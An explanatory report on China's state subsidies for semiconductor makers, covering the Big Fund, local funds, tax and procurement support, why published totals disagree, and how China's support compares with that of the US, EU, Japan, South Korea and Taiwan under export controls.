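# China's chip subsidies compared with the rest of the world's, and what they mean for chip supply under export controls

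## Background on chipmaking, state support and export controls

China's central and local governments subsidize companies that design and make chips through grants, tax breaks, loans and investments. Chips, or semiconductors, are small pieces of silicon carrying the electronic circuits that run computers, phones and cars. The present effort dates from 2014, when the central government published guidelines for the industry and launched a national investment fund to help pay for it. *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (Sutter, Sargent and Singh, 2023), an overview for the US Congress, called the effort unprecedented in scope and scale. The United States, and later the Netherlands and Japan, have restricted the chips and chipmaking machines that Chinese companies may buy. These restrictions, known as export controls, most affect the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

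Whether China's subsidies can make up for export controls depends a good deal on how AI chips are made and which companies can do each step.

### From design to finished chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's supply of computing power, the main parts are logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and an interposer. The logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of HBM next to them hold the data and deliver it fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Both rest on the interposer, usually a thin slice of silicon with dense copper wiring that connects them. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

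Chipmaking starts with engineers designing and testing circuits with billions of components, using software that only a few companies sell. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory, so it sends the finished designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. The foundry's factory, or fab, builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and repeat the process, through hundreds of steps. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, did about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026).

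HBM and logic chips are made in different factories because they need different manufacturing processes. Memory makers produce dies of DRAM, the working memory of an ordinary computer, then stack them and run thousands of tiny vertical wires through the stack. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States do this at scale. SK Hynix, at first the only maker, earns about half of all HBM revenue, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in Heffernan's *The China Chip Shock* (2026). HBM made up about two-thirds of the four leading US chip designers' spending on components at the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

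In the last step, packaging, a factory cuts the wafer into dies, mounts logic and memory on the interposer and seals the package. TSMC does this for most leading AI chips too. Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies are made about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. A shortage of any component or of packaging capacity holds up the finished chip. Packaging was in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM has been since.

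These factories all buy their machines from a small group of toolmakers. In *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, Bown and Wang (2024) name five that dominate: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. China has companies at every step, but most are smaller or further behind.

| Step | Main suppliers to the United States and its allies | Chinese companies |
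|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens EDA | Empyrean |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, Samsung | SMIC |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT (DRAM, early HBM), XMC (early HBM), YMTC (flash) |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | JCET |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC, SMEE |

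Huawei, with its Ascend line, is China's leading designer of AI chips. Like its smaller rivals, it relies on SMIC to manufacture them. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) regard SMIC's limited advanced capacity as a more immediate constraint than Chinese design skill. China is weaker still in memory. CXMT is a large maker of ordinary DRAM, and YMTC makes flash, which keeps data when the power is off. But Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet had HBM in volume in late November 2026. Bown and Wang judge Chinese companies competitive in packaging, which adds little value in its ordinary form, but weak in chipmaking machines and design software.

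### Nodes, lithography and yield

The industry sorts manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, and names them in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The number used to give the width of a chip's smallest feature, which was 130 nm on a 130 nm chip. This stopped being true more than a decade ago, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review treats today's names as generational labels that don't correspond to a physical distance. A smaller number still means denser transistors, the switches that make up a circuit, and so more computing from the same area of silicon. For AI, leading-edge chips are those made at nodes of 7 nm and below. Mature chips, the kind in cars and washing machines, are made at 28 nm and above.

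Process names are only labels, so transistor density is a safer way to compare companies. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million.

Much of that difference comes from lithography, the step that prints the chip's pattern. The older method uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nm in the most advanced machines. The newer one uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm, which can print much finer lines in a single pass. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. A fab without them can still reach about 7 nm by multi-patterning, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn, each slightly offset from the last. This is slower and more wasteful,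 because each extra pass takes machine time that could be used for another wafer and adds another chance of misalignment.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it falls steeply as dies get larger. If defects land at random with an average density D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A escapes them all is

Y = e^(−D × A)

Huawei's top AI chip of 2025 used two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and its successor uses two of about 400 mm². At an illustrative density of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, since it now relies more on SMIC and less on wafers from TSMC.

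When a foundry's yield halves, each working chip costs twice as much to make, because the foundry still pays for the whole wafer. The same machines also produce half as many working chips. A subsidy can cover the extra cost, but to recover the lost output the foundry must improve its process or, if it can find a seller, buy more machines.

### Why chipmaking attracts state money

A leading-edge fab now costs more than $20 billion to build and equip. Samsung's plan to build and expand fabs at two sites in Texas came to $37 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Construction takes years and often runs late. TSMC postponed the start of production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment.

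During those years the fab earns nothing, and it often earns little in its first years of production. A $20 billion plant written off over five years costs its owner $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day, before wages, materials and power, even if it has no customers. Yields are also lowest when a process is new.

Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, which favours those that started earlier. Bown and Wang cite a study by the economists Irwin and Klenow, which found that between 1974 and 1992 the cost of making a DRAM chip fell by 20% each time a producer's cumulative output doubled. If that rate held today, a newcomer five doublings behind the leader, with one thirty-second of its cumulative output, would have costs about three times as high. It would have to match the leader's prices until it had made enough chips to bring its own costs down, so it would need an owner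 or lender willing to accept losses.

Banks and governments have long supported chipmakers. In the 1980s Japanese chipmakers belonged to business groups that included a large bank, and could keep expanding through downturns when their US competitors could not. South Korea's government gave Samsung and Hyundai subsidised credit, and Taiwan's government put $100 million into TSMC's first foundry. The US government had earlier supported its chipmakers through purchases, with its military and space programmes buying about half of the country's integrated circuits in the early 1960s.

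There is a reasonable economic case for some of this support. What one company learns spreads to its suppliers and neighbours, so the benefit to the country can exceed the profit to the investor. Governments also want secure supplies, especially since the shortage of 2021 stopped car plants in the United States and Germany and drew attention to how much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan. Governments compete with each other, too. The US industry's trade association claimed in 2020 that a fab cost 30% more to run in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and up to 50% more than in China, with subsidies accounting for 40–70% of the gap. The association was lobbying for subsidies at the time, so its figures call for some caution, but governments do have an incentive to match a rival's offer.

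### The forms of support

State support, for chip companies, means anything a government gives them on better terms than the market would. It comes in five main forms:

- A grant is money the company never repays. The US Department of Commerce awarded Samsung about $4.7 billion towards its Texas fabs.
- A tax break lets the company keep money it would otherwise owe. China announced in 2020 that advanced fabs would pay no corporate income tax for ten years.
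- A cheap loan carries less interest than a private lender would ask, as South Korea's credit to Samsung and Hyundai did.
- Cheap land lowers the cost of the site. Taiwan's government covers half of a fab's land costs, on a US Department of Commerce analysis that Sutter and colleagues report.
- Equity is a purchase of shares, and counts as support where the state accepts worse terms than a private investor. China's national chip fund owns 8.73% of CXMT, according to Heffernan.

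Equity investment plays a larger part in state support for chipmakers in China than elsewhere. The national fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (usually called the Big Fund), has raised money in three phases since 2014. Provinces and cities run government guidance funds, which start with public money and try to attract other investors. The United States also took equity in August 2025, when it converted grants it had promised Intel into a 9.9% stake.

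A grant is entirely a subsidy, but a state loan or shareholding is only partly one. If a state bank lends a chipmaker $1 billion at 2% interest when a private bank would have charged 6%, the company receives $1 billion, but the subsidy is the $40 million a year it saves in interest. Estimates of Chinese support differ widely depending on whether analysts add up the full amount of financing or only the subsidy within it.

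### Export controls, and the claim that money will beat them

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods to listed countries or companies, or require a licence for it. Those aimed at China's AI industry cover finished AI chips, HBM and chipmaking tools, especially EUV machines. The chip controls push Chinese buyers towards Chinese designs, the HBM controls deprive those designs of the best memory, and the tool controls limit what SMIC and CXMT can make for themselves.

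US rules reach well beyond US companies. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan and South Korea, but the fabs there use American machines and software, so the US government can make them choose between access to that technology and sales to a blacklisted Chinese customer. Restricting tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron required the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments, which came in 2023. The US is still adding rules, most recently in November 2026, when it limited remote access to advanced computing (Yicai Global, *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026).

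Opinions differ on how long export controls can remain effective. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that Chinese industry can increasingly do without American technology, though it credits growing demand and company profits and hardly mentions subsidies. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review expects the controls to constrain China in the short term but leave it less dependent on the West later. Even if China made all its own AI chips, it could still have few of them.

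The claim at issue is the stronger one, that China's state money will eventually overcome the controls and give the country enough advanced chips. It is right only if money is what Chinese chipmakers lack, or if money can buy a substitute for what they lack before the delay matters. Testing the claim means answering a series of questions, each building on the last. How much has the state given outright, and how much has it provided as loans and investments it may get back? How does that compare with what other governments give, and with what private investors and customers put into competing companies? What have Chinese companies made with the money so far, at which nodes and at what yield? Which of the missing machines and memory could a larger budget replace, and how soon? The answers make it possible to estimate how many AI chips China will produce and how that compares with the output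 of Nvidia and its peers. The last question is how the pace of AI progress affects the outcome. Slower progress would give Chinese industry more years to catch up, but it would also change how much those years matter.

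## How to count what the Chinese state spends on chips

China's government does not publish a total for its support to chipmakers. Arrian Ebrahimi, who writes about chip policy, says the country lacks disclosure standards for public spending like those in the United States. Every total is therefore an outsider's estimate, pieced together from fund registrations, press reports and company accounts. The estimates for roughly the same decade run from under $100 billion to over $300 billion, and most of the gap comes from what each author chose to count.

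### The Big Fund

The national chip fund is the best documented part of the state's spending on chips. It consists of three investment companies, which raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Together they raised 686.7 billion yuan, or about $97 billion at each year's exchange rate.

| Phase | Capital (billion yuan) | Capital (billion dollars) | Finance ministry's share | Ministry's money (billion yuan) |
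|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, 2014 | 138.7 | 20 | 36.47% | 51 |
| II, 2019 | 204 | 29 | 11.02% | 22 |
| III, 2024 | 344 | 47.5 | 17.4% | 60 |

Ebrahimi gives the ministry's share in the first two phases, and heise online's *Big Fund III* gives it in the third; the last column follows by multiplication. The ministry is the largest shareholder in each phase, but its stakes add up to only about 133 billion yuan, a fifth of the total. Most of the rest belongs to state-owned banks, state-owned companies and the investment arms of local governments. In the third phase, for example, China Development Bank's investment company holds 10.5%, the Shanghai government's Guosheng Group 8.7% and China Construction Bank 6.3%. Some private companies invested in the second phase, and their money should not count as state support.

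A fund's capital is the amount its shareholders have promised, which the managers may take years to collect and invest. By March 2022, 29 months after the second phase opened, its managers had announced investments of 79 billion yuan, or 39% of its capital. Some of that capital was still unused when the government was preparing a third phase, according to Financial Times sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *China Struggles to Raise $41 Billion to Boost Fab Tool Production*. A corruption investigation had made investors more hesitant, and few promising Chinese toolmakers were left to back.

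The Big Fund's third phase was registered in May 2024 and began operating on the last day of that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending*. By mid-2025 it had not raised its full 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), although GuruFocus reported that people close to the fund expected the shortfall to be temporary. The $47.5 billion is therefore not what China spent on chips in 2024. Spread over five years, it would come to $9.5 billion a year. Over 15 years, the period Bork gives for the fund's support in *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*, it would come to $3.2 billion a year. Words such as "raised", "registered", "planned" or "up to" before a figure usually mean that nobody has checked how much of the money reached a company.

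### Where the third phase has put its money

Two-thirds of the first phase's investments went to chip manufacturing and only 6% to equipment and materials. They covered 23 companies and 75 projects, including SMIC, YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. To fill gaps in the supply chain, the managers of the third phase planned to favour lithography and chip-design software, Tom's Hardware reported in 2025, because some Chinese etching and deposition machines were already good enough to improve without the fund's help. Headlines in DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* show investments in a unit of the toolmaker Piotech that works on bonding stacked chips together, in September 2025, and in Nantong Crystal, a materials supplier, that November.

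Larger sums have since gone into fabs. At the end of December 2025 SMIC announced that SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs its most advanced production, would issue $7.78 billion of new shares. The Big Fund put in less than a quarter of that, judging by the stakes before and after the issue, which 聯合新聞網's *國家隊強力背書！ 大陸國家大基金持股中芯國際升至9.25%* gives. The fund's first two phases bought none of the new shares, and each of their holdings shrank by 35.5% (the first phase's, for instance, from 14.56% to 9.39%), so the new shares must make up 35.5% of the enlarged company. The third phase took 8.36% of the enlarged company, which cost about $1.8 billion. Two other new investors paid about $1.4 billion between them, and existing shareholders, presumably SMIC itself, paid the remaining $4.5 billion or so.

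In October 2026 the Big Fund's third phase bought into a new fab in Wuxi owned by Hua Hong, China's second big foundry. 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) gives the fab company's new capital as $4.17 billion. A vehicle of the third phase holds 15% of that, a Wuxi investment company 20%, a China Development Bank vehicle 14%, and Hua Hong's own companies the other 51%. If everyone paid in proportion, the Big Fund's part was about $630 million. The fab will use specialty processes, which are mostly mature nodes adapted for products such as power chips, and won't make AI processors.

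These two stakes add up to about $2.5 billion, or 5% of the third phase's capital. The list is incomplete. The pace may also pick up, since DIGITIMES reported in November 2026 that the fund was turning from targeted investments to large-scale manufacturing and acquisitions of equipment companies. Some of the money will go elsewhere. The third phase launched a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies in January 2025, and DIGITIMES reported in March 2026 that the Big Fund had backed a $362 million investment in Galbot, which makes humanoid robots.

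A large transaction can also bring a chipmaker no cash. SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, about $6 billion, to the Big Fund and four other owners of its Beijing subsidiary in exchange for their 49% of that subsidiary (Cao 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The Big Fund had paid for its stake in the subsidiary years earlier, so adding this deal to the earlier investment would count the same money twice.

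### Provinces and cities

Local government spending, which a count of national programmes leaves out, is probably the largest unknown in any total. Local governments often put in at least as much as the national fund. The Wuxi company's 20% of the new Hua Hong fab cost about $830 million on the same assumption, a third more than the Big Fund's stake. Investors owned by Hubei province backed a $2.9 billion expansion of the memory maker YMTC in 2025. The Big Fund took no part in it, according to DIGITIMES.

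Simply adding local programmes to national ones can count the same money twice. Fortune (2024) reported that investment firms linked to local governments are among the owners of the Big Fund's third phase. Shanghai's Guosheng Group alone has promised about 30 billion yuan, or 8.7% of the capital. An analyst who lists 344 billion yuan for the Big Fund and then adds everything Shanghai spends on chips would count those 30 billion yuan twice.

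Money can pass through several such layers. In June 2026 a group of investors set up a fund of 3.91 billion yuan for chip research. An investment company affiliated with CXMT holds 30% of it, a fund owned by Shanghai 20% and an affiliate of the toolmaker AMEC 7.7% (Avcioglu 2026, *Chinese chip firms launch $577M fund to boost tech race*). The Big Fund had invested in both CXMT and AMEC. Some of the 3.91 billion yuan may therefore have left the finance ministry years ago, gone through the Big Fund to a chipmaker, and then been invested in the new fund.

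The remedy is to count at only one point in the chain. Counting at the company that builds the fab works best, because it also excludes money a fund has not yet invested. It takes more effort, since the analyst has to look up every project's shareholders in the company register and trace each one back to its owners.

### Taxes, loans, land and power

Tax relief involves no payment, so lists of investments leave it out. Production lines at 28 nm or below are exempt from corporate income tax for ten years, according to Sutter and colleagues. This covers mature 28 nm lines as well as 7 nm ones. Lines at 65 nm or below are exempt for five years, and those at 130 nm or below for two. Chipmakers can also import machines and materials duty-free.

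An income tax exemption saves a company money only if it makes a profit. SMIC made an operating profit of over $2 billion in 2022, according to Ebrahimi. At China's standard rate of 25%, a full exemption would have saved it about $500 million that year. CXMT lost 21.13 billion yuan between 2023 and 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, so an exemption would have saved it nothing.

Cheap loans may be worth more than tax relief, but they are harder to measure. *Far From Normal*, a survey by the research firm Rhodium Group of support for the whole Chinese economy, cites OECD work on 13 industries in which below-market borrowing made up more than half of all state support to Chinese companies. It is hard to tell what a private lender would have charged a Chinese chipmaker, because the state owns most of the large banks and lenders often assume that the government would rescue a favoured borrower.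 That assumption lowers the interest rate even at a private bank, so the company gains although no public body has paid anything.

State banks also supply money as equity, as China Development Bank did in Wuxi, so a tally of loans alone understates their part.

Subsidies for land and power are even harder to count. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, told the US Trade Representative that China gives its chipmakers free or discounted land and reduced utility rates. Rhodium Group's survey supports the claim about land, finding that Chinese local governments systematically keep industrial land cheap and build factories and infrastructure in industrial parks, which they rent out at a discount. But it found no evidence that China subsidises energy more widely than comparable countries. Manufacturers of every kind benefit from the land discount, and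 nobody has worked out the chip industry's share.

### Public buyers

The state also supports Chinese chip companies as a customer. Regulators told data centres in 2024 to use at least 50% domestic chips, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. By 2027, the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai aim for 100% and 70% respectively, and Guangdong province set a target of 70% for 2025. Beijing and Ningxia subsidise buying domestic AI chips, and Chengdu and Guizhou subsidise renting them. A draft rule for government purchasing would give domestic products a 20% price preference.

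When a public buyer chooses a Chinese chip, only the premium it pays over the price of an equivalent foreign chip counts as state support. If a city data centre pays 120 yuan for a Chinese chip that does the work of a 100-yuan foreign one, the support is 20 yuan. The chip's designer books all 120 yuan as ordinary revenue, so its accounts show no subsidy. A rental subsidy is less direct, because the city pays it to an AI company or a data centre and it reaches the designer only as extra demand. Where export controls have made the foreign chip unavailable, there is no market price to compare with, so the premium can only be guessed.

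The largest sum in recent news is for a $295 billion network of AI data centres that the Chinese government is planning, which would have to use 80% domestic chips, The Decoder reported from Bloomberg. Long-term government bonds and state funds would pay for most of it, and bank loans and private capital for the rest. The $295 billion shouldn't be added to the chip industry's subsidies, because it includes buildings and equipment that Chinese chipmakers don't sell, and the chips themselves are a purchase. But a guaranteed customer of that size could help Huawei and its rivals more than a grant, because it makes borrowing for new capacity easier.

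### The package of December 2025 and the plan to 2030

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were considering 200 to 500 billion yuan ($28–70 billion) in new support for chipmakers, on top of existing support. Trivium China's *China reportedly considering tremendously large chip support package* (2025) and Bloomberg's own text, carried in Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025), both described the package as a proposal under discussion. Officials had not yet settled the amounts or which companies would receive them. By late 2026 there was no public sign that the government had adopted any of the package. It may still do so, or may have moved some of the money into other programmes, but for now the package doesn't belong in any total of state chip spending.

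An earlier package had a similar history. In December 2022 Reuters, citing three anonymous sources, reported a plan for more than 1 trillion yuan over five years, mainly in subsidies and tax credits (*China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*, reprinted in The Business Standard). Sutter and colleagues note that within weeks Bloomberg reported that the plan might be on hold, although other reports suggested that new funds were already paying for imported machines. The government never announced a programme of that size. The third phase of the Big Fund, which followed in 2024, is about a third as large and consists of equity.

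In September 2026 the industry ministry and the economic planning agency issued a plan for 2026–30 that also commits no stated amount of public money, at least in the summary that Global Times published. The plan covers all electronics manufacturing and puts chips first among its measures for strengthening the industry's foundations. It targets revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, about 10 trillion more than now, and research spending equal to 3.5% of revenue. Together, these targets imply about 1 trillion yuan of research spending a year by 2030. Companies would pay most of that, and it would cover phones, computers and solar cells as well as chips, though it could easily be misreported as Chinese state spending on chips.

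### Why the published totals disagree

The "over $300 billion" that often appears in the press comes from Sutter and colleagues, who put the Chinese government's outlays at $322 billion by September 2023. They list the parts in a footnote: $150 billion from the 2014 plan, $29 billion for the Big Fund's second phase and $143 billion (44% of the total) for the package that Reuters had reported. Although they call these outlays, all three are announced or leaked sums.

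The Semiconductor Industry Association describes the $150 billion as the intended size of a national fund to which both the central and provincial governments would contribute. The fund's first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan, which is easy to confuse with the $150 billion but is only about $20 billion. Provinces, state companies and later phases of the fund would have had to supply the other $130 billion. If the second phase was part of that plan, as seems likely, the total of $322 billion counts that phase twice.

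The Congressional Research Service, for which Sutter and her colleagues wrote, has since used a much lower figure. Its *Section 301 and China* refers to "over $150 billion in announced state funding", and according to a summary by Legis1, its August 2026 report still does. Subtracting the leaked package and the second phase from the $322 billion gives that amount. The figure has not changed even though the third phase has added $47.5 billion, so it appears to be carried forward from the 2014 plan rather than updated as funding is added.

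Some sources give a total of about $142 billion for 2014–23, usually without a breakdown, so readers can't tell how much of it is equity or whether it includes local money. This figure and the $150 billion one may come from the same announcements, so their similarity doesn't confirm either.

| Total | What it adds up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $322 billion (Sutter and colleagues, 2023) | The 2014 plan, Big Fund II and the package reported in 2022 | Announcements only; 44% never confirmed |
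| Over $150 billion (Congressional Research Service) | Announced state funding | Does not show what was spent |
| About $142 billion, 2014–23 | Usually not itemised | Cannot be checked or compared |
| About $97 billion, 2014–24 | Capital of the Big Fund's three phases | Leaves out local money, tax relief and loans; not all invested |

The Big Fund's $97 billion is the most reliable of these figures, but it covers only one instrument. Local equity, tax relief, grants and cheap loans could well bring total state financing since 2014 to $150 billion or more, though nobody has yet documented that total by adding up what recipients received. The $322 billion figure is not a suitable measure of money spent.

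### What company accounts show and miss

Adding up announcements shows which tools a government uses, but gives little indication of how much money companies received. The main alternative is to measure the support that actually reached companies in a given year. An analyst uses the annual reports of listed chipmakers to find the grants they received, the tax they paid compared with the normal rate, and the interest on their loans. This method can still miss some support. Rhodium Group explains that Chinese accounting lets a company either record a grant as income or subtract it from the cost of the equipment it helped to buy. In the second case, a search of the income statement won't find the grant.

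The larger problem is that unlisted companies don't have to publish accounts. The OECD's 2019 study of chip subsidies covered 21 listed companies, only two of them Chinese. Several of the companies that matter most under export controls are unlisted, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which makes lithography machines, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker in which Huawei has invested. Ebrahimi found no public figures for SiCarrier. A total built from accounts is therefore likely to be too low, especially where the state is trying hardest to replace foreign machines.

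Ebrahimi tried to fill part of the gap for toolmakers. For listed companies, he took each quarter's ten largest shareholders and worked out how much newly issued stock they had bought. He ignored trades in existing shares, which bring the company no money. For unlisted companies, he collected press reports of funding rounds and estimated subsidies by scaling from the listed companies' figures. If SMEE's reported profit was twice the average of the listed toolmakers, for example, he would assume that its normal tax bill was also twice the average. He concedes that this method fails for individual companies (a few came out with negative tax credits) but considers it reliable for the group. The group estimate would also be wrong if unlisted toolmakers generally receive more support than listed ones, which is plausible for those working on lithography.

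His results depend heavily on the definition of a subsidy. Between 2021 and 2023, the toolmakers received about $1.65 billion in grants and tax credits. Government funds and state-owned companies bought $5.9 billion of their new shares, and private investors bought another $4.8 billion. State support was therefore $1.65 billion if only grants and tax credits count, and $7.6 billion if the state's share purchases also count in full.

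Purchases by state-owned companies also may not all carry out government policy. Ebrahimi checked whether such companies followed the Big Fund into the same toolmakers within three months and found no consistent pattern. At AMEC, the state-owned shareholders all moved in the same direction in only four of eleven periods. Some of them may have bought for the same reasons as a private investor, and those purchases would not count as state support.

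### From financing to subsidy

The gift in an equity stake, like the gift in a cheap loan, depends on what a private investor would have asked. World Trade Organization rules use the same comparison to decide whether a government's purchase of shares can count as a subsidy. The size of the gift is the subsidy equivalent:

annual subsidy equivalent = amount invested × (return private investors would want − return the state accepts)

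Suppose the Big Fund's third phase invests all of its 344 billion yuan and earns 3% a year, while private investors would have required 10% for the same risk. Both rates are illustrative. The subsidy is then the difference, 7% of 344 billion yuan, or about 24 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) a year. It falls to 17 billion yuan if private investors would have required 8%, and rises to 41 billion if they would have required 15%.

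An annual figure cannot be compared directly with a one-off grant. Over 15 years, 24 billion yuan a year adds up to 361 billion, which is more than the fund itself. But most of that benefit arrives late, and money that arrives late is worth less. Discounted at the same 10%, it comes to

24.1 × (1 − 1.10^−15) / 0.10 ≈ 183 billion yuan

On these assumptions, if the fund gets its capital back at the end, its 344 billion yuan third phase is worth as much to Chinese chip companies as a grant of 183 billion yuan today, or 53% of the total. If the companies fail and the capital is lost, the equivalent grant approaches the full 344 billion yuan.

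The calculation should use the return that investors could reasonably expect when the state bought in. Some of the Big Fund's shares have done well since, but even a stake that ends up earning 15% may have involved a subsidy if private investors thought the venture too risky when it started. If they would have refused to invest on any terms, there is no private rate to put into the formula, and the whole investment is arguably support.

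The subsidy equivalent is the right measure for a trade dispute or for comparing how generous governments are. The full amount matters for working out how many fabs Chinese companies can afford, provided it has been paid in and is counted only once. SMIC can buy as many machines with a billion yuan of cheap equity as with a billion-yuan grant, if the toolmakers are allowed to sell them.

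## How to compare it with what other governments spend

*The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy, 2026) compares China's chip support with that of five other governments. Scott Kennedy studies the Chinese economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His figures cover 2014 to 2023 and come from *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), which the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, produced with Boston Consulting Group.

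| Government | Support, 2014–23 (billion dollars) | China's support as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| China | 142 | – |
| South Korea | 55 | 2.6 |
| European Union | 47 | 3.0 |
| United States | 39 | 3.6 |
| Japan | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Taiwan | 16 | 8.9 |

On these figures China outspent every other government. The other five together spent $174.5 billion, though, which is 23% more than China.

For questions about export controls, the group is the better comparison. Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which depend on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Support from any of these governments can therefore help supply American AI companies. But the five don't pool their money, and Transport Topics' *Global Chips Battle Intensifies With $81B Subsidy Surge* describes the United States and its allies as rivals for the same industry. When the US government pays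 Samsung to build in Texas, part of the money may only move a fab that Samsung would otherwise have built in South Korea. The $174.5 billion therefore buys fewer additional fabs than its size suggests. Chinese provinces also bid against each other, so some of China's total should be discounted for the same reason.

### What the figures count

The $39 billion for the United States is the grant budget of the CHIPS Act, the August 2022 law that pays companies to build chip factories in the country. The table omits a large part of the law's support, a tax credit worth 25% of what a company invests in chip manufacturing. Samsung's grant of about $4.7 billion covers 13% of its $37 billion plan for Texas. A 25% credit on the whole plan would be worth about $9.3 billion, twice the grant.

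Nobody knows yet what the credit will cost, because it has no cap and depends on how much companies build. Samsung's ratio of planned investment to grant money gives a rough estimate. If the same ratio held for all recipients, $39 billion of grants would accompany about $307 billion of investment, and a 25% credit on all of it would cost $77 billion. US support would then total $116 billion, much closer to China's $142 billion. The estimate is too high if companies build less than they planned or some of their spending doesn't qualify, and too low if many companies claim the credit without having won a grant, which the law allows.

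Transport Topics also mentions $75 billion in loans and guarantees. Adding these to the grants would be a mistake because the table already includes the subsidy in them. The law lets the government use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to cover the loans' expected cost.

The US figure is a budget that Congress approved in the ninth of the ten years, although the table's title uses the word "spending". Tom's Hardware's *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* points out that the period ends before the government paid out most of the money. The US total would be far below $39 billion if it included only payments made by the end of 2023, and far above that if it included everything the government had promised by then.

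The table's $47 billion for the EU probably counts money from companies as government support. The European Commission said that its Chips Act, which took effect in 2023, would mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030, or about $47 billion at the 2023 exchange rate. Europe's earlier public programmes were much smaller. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, searched an international database of trade policies for chip programmes announced between 2010 and 2022. The largest European ones they found were a French plan of $5 billion, a joint research project of four countries worth $2 billion and a German programme of $1.7 billion.

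The $142 billion for China is the familiar total, given without a breakdown. Kennedy attributes "over $140 billion" to the Big Fund alone, which cannot be right, since the fund's first two phases had raised only about $49 billion by 2023. A large Chinese figure next to a small American one also helps the trade association lobby for US subsidies.

A count that starts in 2014 also leaves out some of the most important support South Korea and Taiwan gave their chip industries, which came decades earlier, when they were trying to catch up as China is now. According to Goldberg and colleagues' history of the industry, South Korea's government paid for most of the country's research on chip technology through the 1980s and ran a public institute that worked with companies such as Samsung. Taiwan's government built a pilot plant with technology from the American company RCA, took on the risk of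 the early research, and later spun off TSMC and its rival UMC. TSMC now pays for its fabs largely from profits that this support helped make possible.

### What each government has added

US support has grown since the table was compiled. By January 2025 the Department of Commerce had awarded more than $30 billion of the grants, some of which the government later exchanged for shares in Intel. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% for factories and equipment that enter service in 2026 or later. At the higher rate, the credit would be worth $13 billion on Samsung's whole Texas plan and $107 billion on the hypothetical $307 billion of investment. As written, the credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026.

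In Europe, national governments pay most of the aid, and the European Commission has to approve it. Germany is giving €5 billion to a fab in Dresden that TSMC is building with three European companies. It had also promised Intel €9.9 billion for two fabs in Magdeburg, almost a quarter of the Chips Act's €43 billion, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025 before building anything. Some of the aid announced in China has probably also gone unpaid, with less publicity.

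Japan has expanded its support the most relative to its figure in the table. Its main programmes of 2020 and 2021 came to about $15 billion, close to the $17.5 billion that Kennedy lists. In November 2024 the government announced a plan to provide at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by the financial year 2030, including loan guarantees and investments as well as grants. One of the main beneficiaries is Rapidus, a new company that aims to make 2 nm chips, so more of Japan's money is now going to leading-edge chips.

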